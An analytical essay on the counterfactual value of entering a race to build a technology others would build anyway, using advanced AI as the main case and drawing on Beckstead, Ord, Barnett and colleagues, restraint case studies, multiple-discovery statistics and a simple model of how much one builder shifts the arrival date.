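# Building a technology that others will build anyway: the value of a few months and the influence of early builders

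## What the question asks

Several organisations can often build the same technology at about the same time, which makes it hard to say what any one of them contributes by building it. This matters more when the technology could do great harm as well as great good. Philosophers, economists and historians of invention have each worked on parts of the problem. The leading current case is advanced artificial intelligence, because several people who develop AI have justified their work partly by saying that somebody else would do it otherwise.

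In a simplified case, five organisations are each within a few months of building an AI system that can do a research scientist's work unsupervised. A sixth has the money, can hire the engineers and could finish at roughly the same time. It has to decide whether to build one too.

Joining could change when the capability first exists. The sixth organisation might build it before any of the five would have. It might also change the date indirectly, by alarming the others into hurrying or by hiring away their best people and slowing them down.

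Joining could also change the direction of development, including what kind of system people end up with, how carefully its makers test it, and what habits and rules form around it. A newcomer might publish a safety technique that everyone adopts, or it might win customers by skipping a test and lead its rivals to skip it too.

An extra builder can also change who finishes first. Suppose the fastest of the five would have finished on 3 May, and the sixth finishes on 1 May. The date hardly changes, but a different organisation now owns the first working system, with a two-day lead over the next builder. That lead is probably worth nothing. It is uncertain whether a six-month lead would let the first builder set terms that later ones have to accept.

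### What would have happened otherwise

Each of these effects is a difference between a world in which the sixth organisation joins and one in which it stays out. That difference is the organisation's *counterfactual impact*. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, estimated his own in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, an interview at a 2025 conference. He said that without him, things might have come "a week or two" later.

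His figure is small because he thinks his *replaceability* was high, meaning that others would have done much the same work if he had not. Many researchers developed AI over decades, he told the interviewer, whereas the absence of a Newton or an Einstein might have held up progress for decades. Nobody can check such an estimate, since it concerns a world that never existed, and a person judging his own case has reasons to shade it. (In Hinton's case they pull both ways, as a small number reduces the credit along with the blame.)

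How much a sixth organisation speeds up the technology depends on what its engineers and investors would have done if it had never opened, which is easy to overlook. Some of the engineers would have joined the other five and made them faster, and some of the investors' money would have followed. So six organisations may reach the capability only a little sooner than five would have, even if the sixth does an impressive amount of work.

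The philosopher Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, makes a similar point about whole civilisations. Causing a permanent increase in the speed of progress is worth far less if the increase would have come eventually than if it never would have, because whoever causes it has only brought forward the date. Ord thinks the agricultural revolution was probably bound to come, as it began independently in at least five parts of the world. He is less sure about the phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once.

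### Sooner, or somewhere else

The main distinction in this subject, between speeding up development and changing its trajectory, comes from Beckstead's doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead pictures the future as a collection of graphs, each with time on the horizontal axis and something that matters, such as people's wealth, happiness or technology, on the vertical axis. Speeding up development moves the world along these curves faster, while a *trajectory change* alters the curves themselves.

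Ord uses *advancement* for a stricter version of the first idea, in which the whole curve shifts earlier and keeps its shape. If a vaccine due in June arrives in March, and everything that depended on it also comes three months sooner, that is an advancement. A delay is the same shift in the other direction. If the vaccine's makers instead give away the recipe, and this establishes a lasting custom that anyone may copy any vaccine, they have changed the trajectory, regardless of when the vaccine arrives.

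Beckstead's examples are the light bulb and the United States Constitution. If Thomas Edison had not invented the bulb, someone else would have done so later, so his main contribution beyond the immediate benefits was to make it arrive sooner. The Constitution came out of deliberation among a particular set of men and could easily have been a different document. Historians call such an outcome contingent, meaning that it would have gone differently without certain choices or events. Beckstead thinks that many other inventions, including computers and the printing press, probably resemble the bulb. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to steer a technology by being early to it, though the rules and habits around an inevitable invention can still be contingent.

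*Past and future trajectory changes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the conditions a change must meet to count as a trajectory change. Its effects must last extremely long, it must matter morally, and it must not be something that would have happened a bit later anyway. The last condition excludes much of what builders take credit for. If a company introduces a sensible safety test one year before its rivals would have, it has produced an advancement in safety testing. That may be well worth having, but it is a gain in speed and not a trajectory change.

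For an early choice to last, something has to hold it in place. An outcome shows *path dependence* when it depends on the order of earlier events, even small ones. The usual example, which Beckstead repeats, is the QWERTY keyboard. The layout happened to suit typewriter makers, many people learned it, and by then there were advantages in everyone using the same one. *Lock-in* is the end state of such a process, when an outcome has become very hard to reverse. A constitution that only a large supermajority can amend comes close to lock-in.

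The most extreme trajectory changes involve *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A ten-kilometre asteroid heading for the Earth would pose such a risk. The Forum essay uses "trajectory change" only for improvements other than preventing such catastrophes. Beckstead's usage includes them, which makes it more convenient for discussing a technology that might cause one.

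Beckstead argues that the trajectory matters far more than the speed. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of surviving 100 trillion, which makes the expected future at least 10 billion years long. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a million is then worth 10,000 expected years of civilisation, while he thinks a realistic effort to speed up progress would gain decades at best. The comparison depends on valuing a year in the remote future as much as a year now, which many people reject. It also concerns what humanity as a whole could do. One builder among six might have a real, if small, effect on the date and no detectable effect on the trajectory, and in that case the greater importance of the trajectory would not settle what that builder should do.

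### The value of entry

The considerations so far fit into one expression:

**value of entry = (months moved × value of a month) + (change in the probability of a better path × how much better that path is)**

"Months moved" is the number of months by which entry brings the technology forward, after everyone else has reacted. It is negative if entry causes a delay. "Value of a month" is how much better or worse the world is for having the technology one month sooner. It can be positive or negative, because having the technology sooner means earlier cures but less time for testing.

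The second term covers direction. "Change in the probability of a better path" is how far entry raises or lowers the chance that development goes well in some lasting way. "How much better that path is" measures the gap between the good path and the alternative. The gap is vast if the alternative is extinction, and close to nothing if all paths end up in the same place. (With more than two paths, one adds up the change in probability times the value for each.)

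Who builds the technology first is not a separate term, because it matters only through its effect on the other quantities. For example, a careful leader might make the better path more likely, while a frightening one might make everybody hurry.

The speed of progress can affect where it leads, so valuing the two separately risks counting the same effect twice. Beckstead gives a deliberately rough calculation for progress in general. Suppose the next century carries a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this ends in extinction. Suppose also that passing through the period in 99 years instead of 100 makes the initial war 1% less likely. The risk of extinction then falls by one in a hundred million, which on his estimate of humanity's future is worth 100 expected years of civilisation. He accepts that someone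 else might calculate a loss of 100 years, but he doubts that the effects cancel out.

Such effects need a fixed place in the expression. The natural rule is to count everything that follows from the date alone, regardless of who builds the technology, in the value of a month. This includes any effect of the date on the risk of catastrophe. The second term then covers only what changes because of which organisation the entrant is and how it builds.

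The two terms can have opposite signs, and for AI companies that describe themselves as careful, they may well usually do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges this about Anthropic, the AI company he runs. He writes that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Some invented numbers, in arbitrary units, show how easily the total changes sign.

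| Case | Months moved | Value of a month | Change in probability | How much better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful entrant, calm rivals | 1 | −2 | +1 point | 500 | +3 |
| The same entrant, but rivals hurry | 4 | −2 | +1 point | 500 | −3 |
| The same entrant, with less influence than it hoped | 1 | −2 | +0.1 point | 500 | −1.5 |
| A careless entrant, in a world where sooner is better | 1 | +2 | −1 point | 500 | −3 |

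In the first three rows, the entrant has the same intentions and perhaps the same staff. The verdict depends on how rivals respond and on whether a one-percentage-point change in the chance of a good future is realistic. The entrant has to decide without knowing either.

The expression also makes sense only if someone else would eventually build the technology. If nobody else would, the effect of entry can't be measured in months, because without it the technology would never exist.

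### Two positions, and three conclusions from one premise

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies humanity will develop, and in what order. On this view, a builder can only hasten a technology or leave it to others.

Amodei holds that when many actors can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it, so a company that builds carefully can make the whole industry less risky than it would be without that company.

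People can reject the first position without accepting the second. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied to Barnett and colleagues that differential technology development (choosing to advance some technologies ahead of others) is achievable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what the market rewards. But builders' good intentions do not reassure him, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. If he is right, legislators, rather than builders, may have the most influence over AI's direction.

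People who believe that the technology "will be built anyway" have drawn quite different conclusions from this. The most modest is that building it is permissible. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton told the *New York Times* he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. The excuse has some force, provided that the other person would have done the work in much the same way and at much the same time, but it is not a reason to build.

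A stronger conclusion is that one *should* build the technology, and preferably first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who would soon co-found OpenAI, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a selection from court filings. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the company's aims for its AI model Claude, contains a milder version of the argument. The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others, and it calls this "a calculated bet".

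This conclusion fits awkwardly with Hinton's excuse, which depends on one builder being much like another, because Altman's proposal makes sense only if builders differ. A person can hold both views by saying that who builds the technology hardly affects when it arrives but greatly affects the direction it takes. The claim about direction then needs its own evidence. The difference between builders can also look different to people inside an organisation. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk that the structure under negotiation gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over the resulting AI. OpenAI was meant to keep such power away from Google, and now the same worry had arisen about Musk, one of its own backers.

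The third conclusion is that restraint is pointless. Barnett and colleagues write that barriers to a technology "will only delay the inevitable". In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin finds a "collective fatalism" of this kind across the AI industry. He argues that an indefinite pause is impractical if someone is going to invent the technology sooner or later. But pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, could still allow enough time to put safeguards in place.

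Calling restraint pointless because it will only delay a technology means assuming that the delay doesn't matter, and hardly anyone in the dispute believes that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that even an extra year or two spent on getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Barnett and colleagues want full automation sooner, partly because it could bring medical cures that extend the lives of billions of people now alive. If they are right about the cures, a great many people would die because of a successful delay. That is a reason to oppose restraint, but it depends on the delay making a difference.

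## The argument that it will be built anyway

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They had previously worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and according to *You Better Mechanize*, a commentary on the company's launch, many people disliked the change of plan. Their essay of October 2025 is the strongest recent statement of the view that somebody will build advanced AI regardless. It ends with a job advertisement. The argument of Barnett and colleagues goes roughly like this:

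1. Inventions follow soon after their prerequisites exist.
2. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies.
3. Attempts to prevent a technology fail if it offers large, quick advantages that nothing else can supply.
4. AI that can do every human job is such a technology.
5. Its benefits will far exceed its costs.
6. So people should help to bring it about sooner.

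Most of the evidence that inventions come soon after they become possible is about pairs of inventors who reached nearly the same result at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice for an almost identical design. A more recent example is GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

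Proponents of this argument cite the Aztecs as evidence that separate societies converge on similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed apart from his for over 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency, the number zero and officials who collected taxes.

To argue that full automation will win, they compare two ways of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, but a factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect full automation to have the same advantage in almost every job, and conclude that a nation that refuses such AI would quickly fall far behind.

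The essay starts from inventions that somebody made, so it can't turn up the ones that people missed. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, gives examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, in 1733. People in England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

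Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, criticizes the comparison with the Aztecs. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys, and the Maya built long, paved roads, but nobody there used wheels for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas, which can pull a cart. Wheeled transport reached Mexico only because the Spanish brought it, which is evidence that useful technologies spread, but not that every society invents them.

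I think this weakens the premise about separate societies more than the conclusion about AI. Today's AI developers read each other's papers, buy the same chips and hire each other's staff. They are more like many inventors within one society, and only one of them has to succeed for the technology to be built.

### Bostrom's conjecture and Dafoe's mechanism

A much older and more guarded version of the argument is the "technological completion conjecture", which the philosopher Bostrom (2009) proposed in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. If people neglect one route to a capability, they may reach it by another,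 or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds.

Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would ever produce it. Or a capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though the rest of science continues. A permanent, worldwide ban on one kind of AI would be an example of the second. The conjecture assumes that such a ban would fail, so citing it as proof of that would be circular.

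The conjecture also specifies no dates, so a capability that arrives in nine hundred years satisfies it as well as one that arrives next year. Having a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it. Bostrom adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies appear, the laws and customs around them, individual choices and chance.

The conjecture lacks a reason why people would go ahead with something they could leave alone. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that competition compels them to. He repeated the argument ten years later, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Opponents of technological determinism often say that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".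 A group can live however it likes for a while, but it needs resources to keep going, and eventually it has to hold its own against its neighbours. Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to adopt it or lose ground.

His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for 200 to 250 years, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. In 1853 Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan had a government determined to learn everything it could from the West.

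For this mechanism to work, somebody must already have the technology, the advantage must be large enough to threaten those without it, and the threat must be able to reach them. The sea protected Japan for a long time. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks fear of falling behind a rival still moves governments. But if nobody has built the technology yet, nobody can use it to threaten others as Perry threatened Japan. Builders are then reacting to their expectation that a rival will build it, and that expectation can change.

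The Japanese policy eventually collapsed, but it lasted for more than two centuries, so it is not clearly a failure. Anyone trying to hold back a dangerous technology would probably be quite satisfied with a delay that long.

### Attempts at restraint

The leading example in the essay is nuclear weapons. They are far more powerful than any conventional alternative, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Yet Maas reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that they undertook or considered. Most of the governments that looked into a uniquely powerful weapon therefore decided to do without it. (Some could shelter behind an ally's weapons, which is arguably a substitute.)

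This is compatible with the restraint premise if the premise is only that someone will build the technology, since one builder is enough. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that every state must build it or be left behind, as Barnett and colleagues predict for nations that refuse AI.

Encryption is a slightly different case, because the government was trying to control the spread of a technology that already existed. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let the authorities read encrypted messages. These efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the Internet. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century also failed, because smugglers took the designs abroad.

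In both cases, however, the technology already existed, and the government was trying to control who could get it. Nobody had tried to stop the invention of encryption. A technology that doesn't exist yet can't be smuggled or copied, so these failures are weak evidence about attempts to prevent the first version.

Nuclear power looks like a success for restraint. Barnett and colleagues reply that a technology is easy to constrain if substitutes work about as well for nearly the same price, and that countries without nuclear power could burn coal or gas. They have a point, but *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger, reports that restricting nuclear power sometimes leads to tens of billions of dollars in losses and thousands of deaths a year.

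The restrictions also affected the price of nuclear power. At first, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of nuclear plants by a constant fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. From around 1970, companies built fewer plants and ran fewer small experiments because of regulation and public opposition, so they learned less about building cheaply. The substitutes are therefore cheaper than nuclear power partly because of the restraint, so their lower price can't fully explain why the restraint was possible.

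Drago makes a related point about fossil fuels, which for a long time had no good substitute. Governments and investors funded renewable energy before it could compete, and supported it until it could. If people can create a substitute on purpose, a technology that is irreplaceable today may not stay that way.

The remaining case is human cloning, which Barnett and colleagues admit "appears to be a genuine counterexample". They reply that even fully developed cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one human generation. This is a reasonable reply, because a government that cloned its best physicists would have to wait some twenty-five years for the clones to start work, and few politicians plan that far ahead.

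But it also means that restraint has already worked for a generation, much longer than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

### Whether anything could count against the premise

Drago objects that the claim narrows as the essay goes on. At first the claim is that technologies emerge almost spontaneously when the conditions are right, but later it is that only those with a decisive advantage are sure to emerge. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because one can describe anything built early as decisive and anything left unbuilt as unimportant.

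Narrowing a claim by adding conditions usually improves it, but these conditions come without numbers. They don't specify how much worse than the original a substitute can be, or what counts as "quick". There is no deadline either, so one can always describe a restraint that still holds as a delay that hasn't ended yet.

Someone could fix this by deciding, before looking at any cases, that the premise covers technologies that would add at least 1% to a country's income within ten years and have no alternative at less than twice the cost. They could also say how many years of restraint would count as a failure of the premise. Barnett and colleagues do neither, so the premise remains a plausible generalisation that nobody can really test.

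Two other cases in Heninger's research would make interesting tests. One is geoengineering, which here means cooling the Earth by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. It could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, yet climate scientists and campaigners have effectively prevented even research into it. The other is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought forward the covid vaccines by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that between 100,000 and a million people died because the trials weren't used.

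A defender of the premise could answer that the large benefits of geoengineering are decades away, and that ordinary vaccine trials were a slow substitute. A better answer is that nobody could keep most of the gains for themselves. It's not clear that Pfizer would have earned much more by finishing its vaccine a month or two earlier. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who would gain the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

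If that is right, the premise must also require that the builder can keep a good share of the benefits. AI seems to meet this condition better than nuclear power or geoengineering. That supports the conclusion that AI will be built anyway, but it also makes past restraint a poorer guide, whether as evidence for or against that conclusion.

The historical record is probably biased as well. Maas argues that people remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties, whereas weapons that nobody built get little attention, such as Edward Teller's planned bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Later observers tend to assume that such projects were never workable, and that states would have raced for them otherwise. People may well underestimate restraint as a result. But Maas and AI Impacts were both looking for examples of restraint, and AI Impacts has not investigated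 most of the cases on its list. Neither has a count of all the tempting technologies, built and unbuilt, so there is no way to work out how often restraint succeeds.

Maas is fairly cautious about AI itself. Restraint has been easier with technologies that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. It has also been easier when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He thinks these features are absent or weaker in AI. Companies can sell each model while developing the next, so they never face a long, unprofitable stretch in which they might give up.

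The premise seems right about AI in a limited sense, in that a single company or country is unlikely to prevent the technology from existing by permanently abstaining. But the evidence does not show that every attempt to slow it down would fail, and Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that delay and regulation may be possible.

### Arrival, date and form

Barnett and colleagues write as if the future course of technology were a single question, but whether a technology arrives, when it arrives and what form it takes are separate questions. Their evidence is much better on the first than on the other two.

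Writing, one of their examples of convergence, began in Mesopotamia some two thousand years before it began in Mesoamerica. That supports the view that people tend to invent writing eventually, but it also shows how widely the date can vary. Bell and Gray arrived at the telephone much closer together, but they lived in the same country and could draw on the same science. Their near-tie shows that neither man made much difference to the date, given what people knew in 1876, but it leaves open when people would have known those things if earlier history had gone differently.

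Dafoe makes a better argument about timing, using AI as the example. Researchers had some of the main ideas behind neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, so the breakthroughs could not have come much earlier. Once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so the breakthroughs were unlikely to come much later. This leaves a window, but the argument doesn't establish how long it is.

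The evidence is thinnest on the form a technology takes. Barnett and colleagues reasonably treat clay tablets, papyrus and bamboo strips as local variations on writing, but local variations can have large effects. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was much more practical for a European alphabet than for a script with thousands of characters, so it changed Europe far more.

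With AI, the dispute about form is mainly over whether to build systems that replace workers or tools that assist them. Drago thinks the tools could stay competitive. They are already useful, and their makers have many individual customers, which gives them faster feedback and helps them cut costs. He would like to see narrow systems that are superhuman at particular scientific problems, cheap models that small businesses run on their own machines, and assistants that each serve one person. He admits he can't guarantee any of this will work.

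The room-cleaning example is a serious objection to his view, since a tool that needs a person can only go as fast as the person. Even so, if assistive tools did well for a decade, that might affect who owns the autonomous systems when they arrive.

One can also accept a good deal of determinism and still reject the essay's conclusion. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist agrees that the way people produce things largely shapes their society. Rice farmers, for example, need shared irrigation, while wheat is better suited to family farms. The writer also thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire because it was too small to run one forever. But how the empire ended still mattered a great deal. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

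The same writer thinks that determinism is a reason to worry about full automation. If the mode of production shapes society, then rulers who no longer need their citizens' labour have less reason to treat them well. Drago also quotes an earlier forecast by Barnett, who saw a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. This doesn't contradict the essay, because Mechanize expects people to live on investments, government support and charity. But whether they receive enough is a political question that the order of inventions doesn't settle.

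### What remains for a builder to change

Drago finds it suspicious that Mechanize is recruiting. He argues that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it, and he compares the company to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. I don't think this is quite fair, because someone can be certain that a hospital will open and still pay the builders to finish it sooner. Barnett and colleagues say openly that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technology or wait for others to build it.

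However, if that is the only choice, their case depends entirely on the date. On their view nobody can change the path, so only the date term remains in the expression for the value of entry.

Mechanize's own evidence suggests that the number of months gained is small. If Bell had given up on the telephone in January 1876, Gray's lawyer would still have filed his notice in February. The more spontaneously inventions appear, the less a new recruit to Mechanize can achieve by helping. For joining to be worthwhile, full automation must be certain but its date must be fairly easy to change. Those two claims are consistent, but the story of Bell and Gray doesn't support the second.

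Barnett and colleagues also need to show that getting the technology a month sooner is worthwhile. *Water Above the Ocean* complains that their essay argues at length that automation is coming, but spends only a paragraph and a half, without evidence, on whether the result will be good. Even a longer defence of automation's benefits would have missed the point, because showing that they exceed the costs would matter if the alternative were never having the technology, and Barnett and colleagues say that there is no such alternative. The relevant comparison is between full automation in one year and full automation in the next. Most of the cures and the wealth come either way, so hastening automation brings them a year sooner but gives up a year of preparation.

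A strict determinist might reply that preparation achieves nothing because the form of the technology is fixed too. That would make the case for speed much easier, but it is the claim with the least evidence. If preparation does help, someone could agree with Barnett and colleagues that full automation is inevitable and still spend a career trying to slow AI down, because they think a year of preparation is worth more than getting cures a year earlier.

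## How many months one builder moves the date

Bell and Gray are only one pair, and a famous one. How much a typical builder changes the date depends on how often an inventor has someone close behind, and how close. Sociologists have been counting such cases for about a century. They use the term *multiple discovery* for two or more people independently making the same discovery or invention.

### Counting independent inventors

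In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiple discoveries, taken mainly from histories of science. It includes calculus, the telephone and sunspots, which four astronomers discovered independently in 1611. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found more than 260 cases, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), a survey by Brian Potter for his newsletter Construction Physics. Merton concluded that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are the ones "requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Barnett and colleagues draw on this work.

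The law professor Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, extends the argument to famous inventions such as the steam engine and the steamboat. He writes that almost every important new technology came from two or more teams at nearly the same time, because inventors respond to the same customers, start from the same knowledge, and face the same physics. They can also all act when a crucial part suddenly gets cheaper or better. If batteries improve dramatically, for example, several people will think of making a portable version of something that used to need a wall socket.

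These are good reasons to expect duplicates, but we can't tell from the lists how common duplicates are, because Ogburn and Thomas collected only multiples. Their 148 multiples would mean that most discoverers had a rival if there were 200 discoveries in total, but that hardly any did if there were a million. Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?* and then reviews studies that started from a whole population of papers or patents. The last row of the table adds Potter's own survey.

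| Sample | What counts as a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,947 academics, surveyed in 1966 | Somebody else gets there first on a current project | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams work on the same or a closely related protein | 2.9% |
| 3,488 new technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduces the term in the same year | 5.6% |
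| 29.3 million biomedical papers | Two papers that later authors habitually cite together | under 0.04% |
| 6.3 million US patents, applied for in 1996–2012 | A formal dispute over who invented something first | 0.02% |
| About 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | Several independent successes or near-successes | 38% |

Each figure has a weakness. In the 1966 survey, Warren Hagstrom found that 1.2% of respondents had already been scooped on their current project. Clancy doubles this, assuming that respondents were on average halfway through their projects. The figure for evolutionary medicine is probably too high, because one author could introduce the same term in two papers.

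The protein data are the best of these. Structural biologists normally deposit each finished model in a shared databank, which keeps it confidential until publication. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working on the same protein, even if one lost the race.

Michaël Bikard of the business school INSEAD looked for "paper twins", pairs of papers that report the same discovery. His algorithm searched for pairs that later authors repeatedly cite side by side in the same brackets, probably because they regard the two as a single discovery. It found 10,927 such pairs, many of them printed back to back in the same issue of a journal. It misses an unknown number of others because it can only detect twins that several later papers cite.

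The patent figure comes from 1,329 decisions that the US patent office made between 1998 and 2014, when it still had to work out which of two applicants had invented something first. It probably understates how many people had the idea. Bikard points out in INSEAD Knowledge that the patent system gives the whole reward to one team, however many thought of the invention. Someone who learns that a rival has filed therefore has good reason to stop work and leave no record.

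Potter took his inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked up the history of each. He counted a rival's design or attempt only if it could plausibly have worked. By that standard, 105 of the inventions had a duplicate of some kind, and 72 had several successes or near-successes. The share didn't vary much between decades, or between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.

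Potter also tried to exclude copies. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both found ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after examining a sample of Goodyear's, and might not have found a way without it. Potter admits that he can't have judged every such case correctly.

### Why valuable ideas have more rivals

Much of the difference between the 38% rate in one study and the 0.02% rate in another comes from what they sampled. Potter studied some of the most important inventions in history, while most patents are for things that few people would ever have looked for.

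Hill and Stein found direct evidence that important work attracts more competitors. They predicted how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only what scientists could have known before starting work on it. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that two teams solved independently earned an average of 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

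Whether anyone would eventually replace a missing discoverer depends heavily on the chance that someone else publishes the idea in a given year. Clancy supposes that a scientist drops an idea and somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it in any given year. The chance that nobody does so within twenty years is then 54–67%. If the yearly chance is 10%, as it might be for an important idea, the chance that nobody does drops to 12%.

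So most papers may be harder to replace than the work of more famous researchers. Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance became clear only afterwards, since few people were looking for them. Potter's list includes some inventions of that kind, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of duplication, but he regards this as weak evidence.

Several rich companies are trying to build an AI system that can do most research, so the idea is far from overlooked. Potter's figure is therefore a better guide to such a system than the rate for ordinary patents. A particular training technique inside the system could be different. If one engineer has an odd idea that nobody else considers promising, other companies might not find it for years.

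Losing one builder could cause a long delay even if the rate of duplication is very high. One of Potter's duplicates is a transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926, twenty-two years before Bell Labs applied to patent its own. Carl Gustaf de Laval's steam turbine came two years before Charles Parsons's. Two German efforts produced the electron microscope, in 1931 and 1932. All of these count as multiples, but a builder using them to estimate how many months it contributes would get very different answers.

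The Cold War is a longer test, because mathematicians in the United States and the Soviet Union worked in partial isolation. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might help. Around 1990 he learned that Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on that kind of problem. Evidently, many capable people can work in a field for decades without finding what their counterparts elsewhere have found.

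### A model of the delay

A simple model illustrates how the delay depends on the number of builders, though it is not a forecast. Suppose that *n* builders work independently and that each has the same chance of success every month, regardless of how long it has been trying. Statisticians call the resulting waiting time exponential.

If one builder alone would need *m* months on average, its chance of success is roughly 1/*m* per month. With *n* builders the chances add up to *n*/*m*, so somebody succeeds after *m*/*n* months on average. If one builder drops out, the average wait rises to *m*/(*n* − 1). The delay is the difference between the two:

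**delay = m/(n − 1) − m/n = m/(n(n − 1))**

The table shows the results if each builder alone would need 60 months.

| Number of builders | Average wait with all of them (months) | Average wait with one fewer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The number of months one builder moves the date shrinks roughly with the square of the number of builders. A sixth organisation joining five others would bring the date forward by two months, from 12 months away to 10.

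When there are very few builders, each one matters a great deal. Merton (1963) similarly warned in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that if funders give only one grant per problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", a discovery that looked inevitable may not happen for a long time. He added that historians usually know who succeeded but not how many others were trying. Nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make success likely within a given period.

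With five builders, removing one delays the technology by an average of three months. In four cases out of five, the missing builder would not have finished first, so its absence changes nothing. In the remaining case it would have won, and the other four need another 15 months on average, so the average over all five cases is one fifth of 15, or three months. A company deciding whether to enter should use this average, since it doesn't yet know whether it would win. Historians who already know who won should use something closer to 15 months when they estimate the winner's effect.

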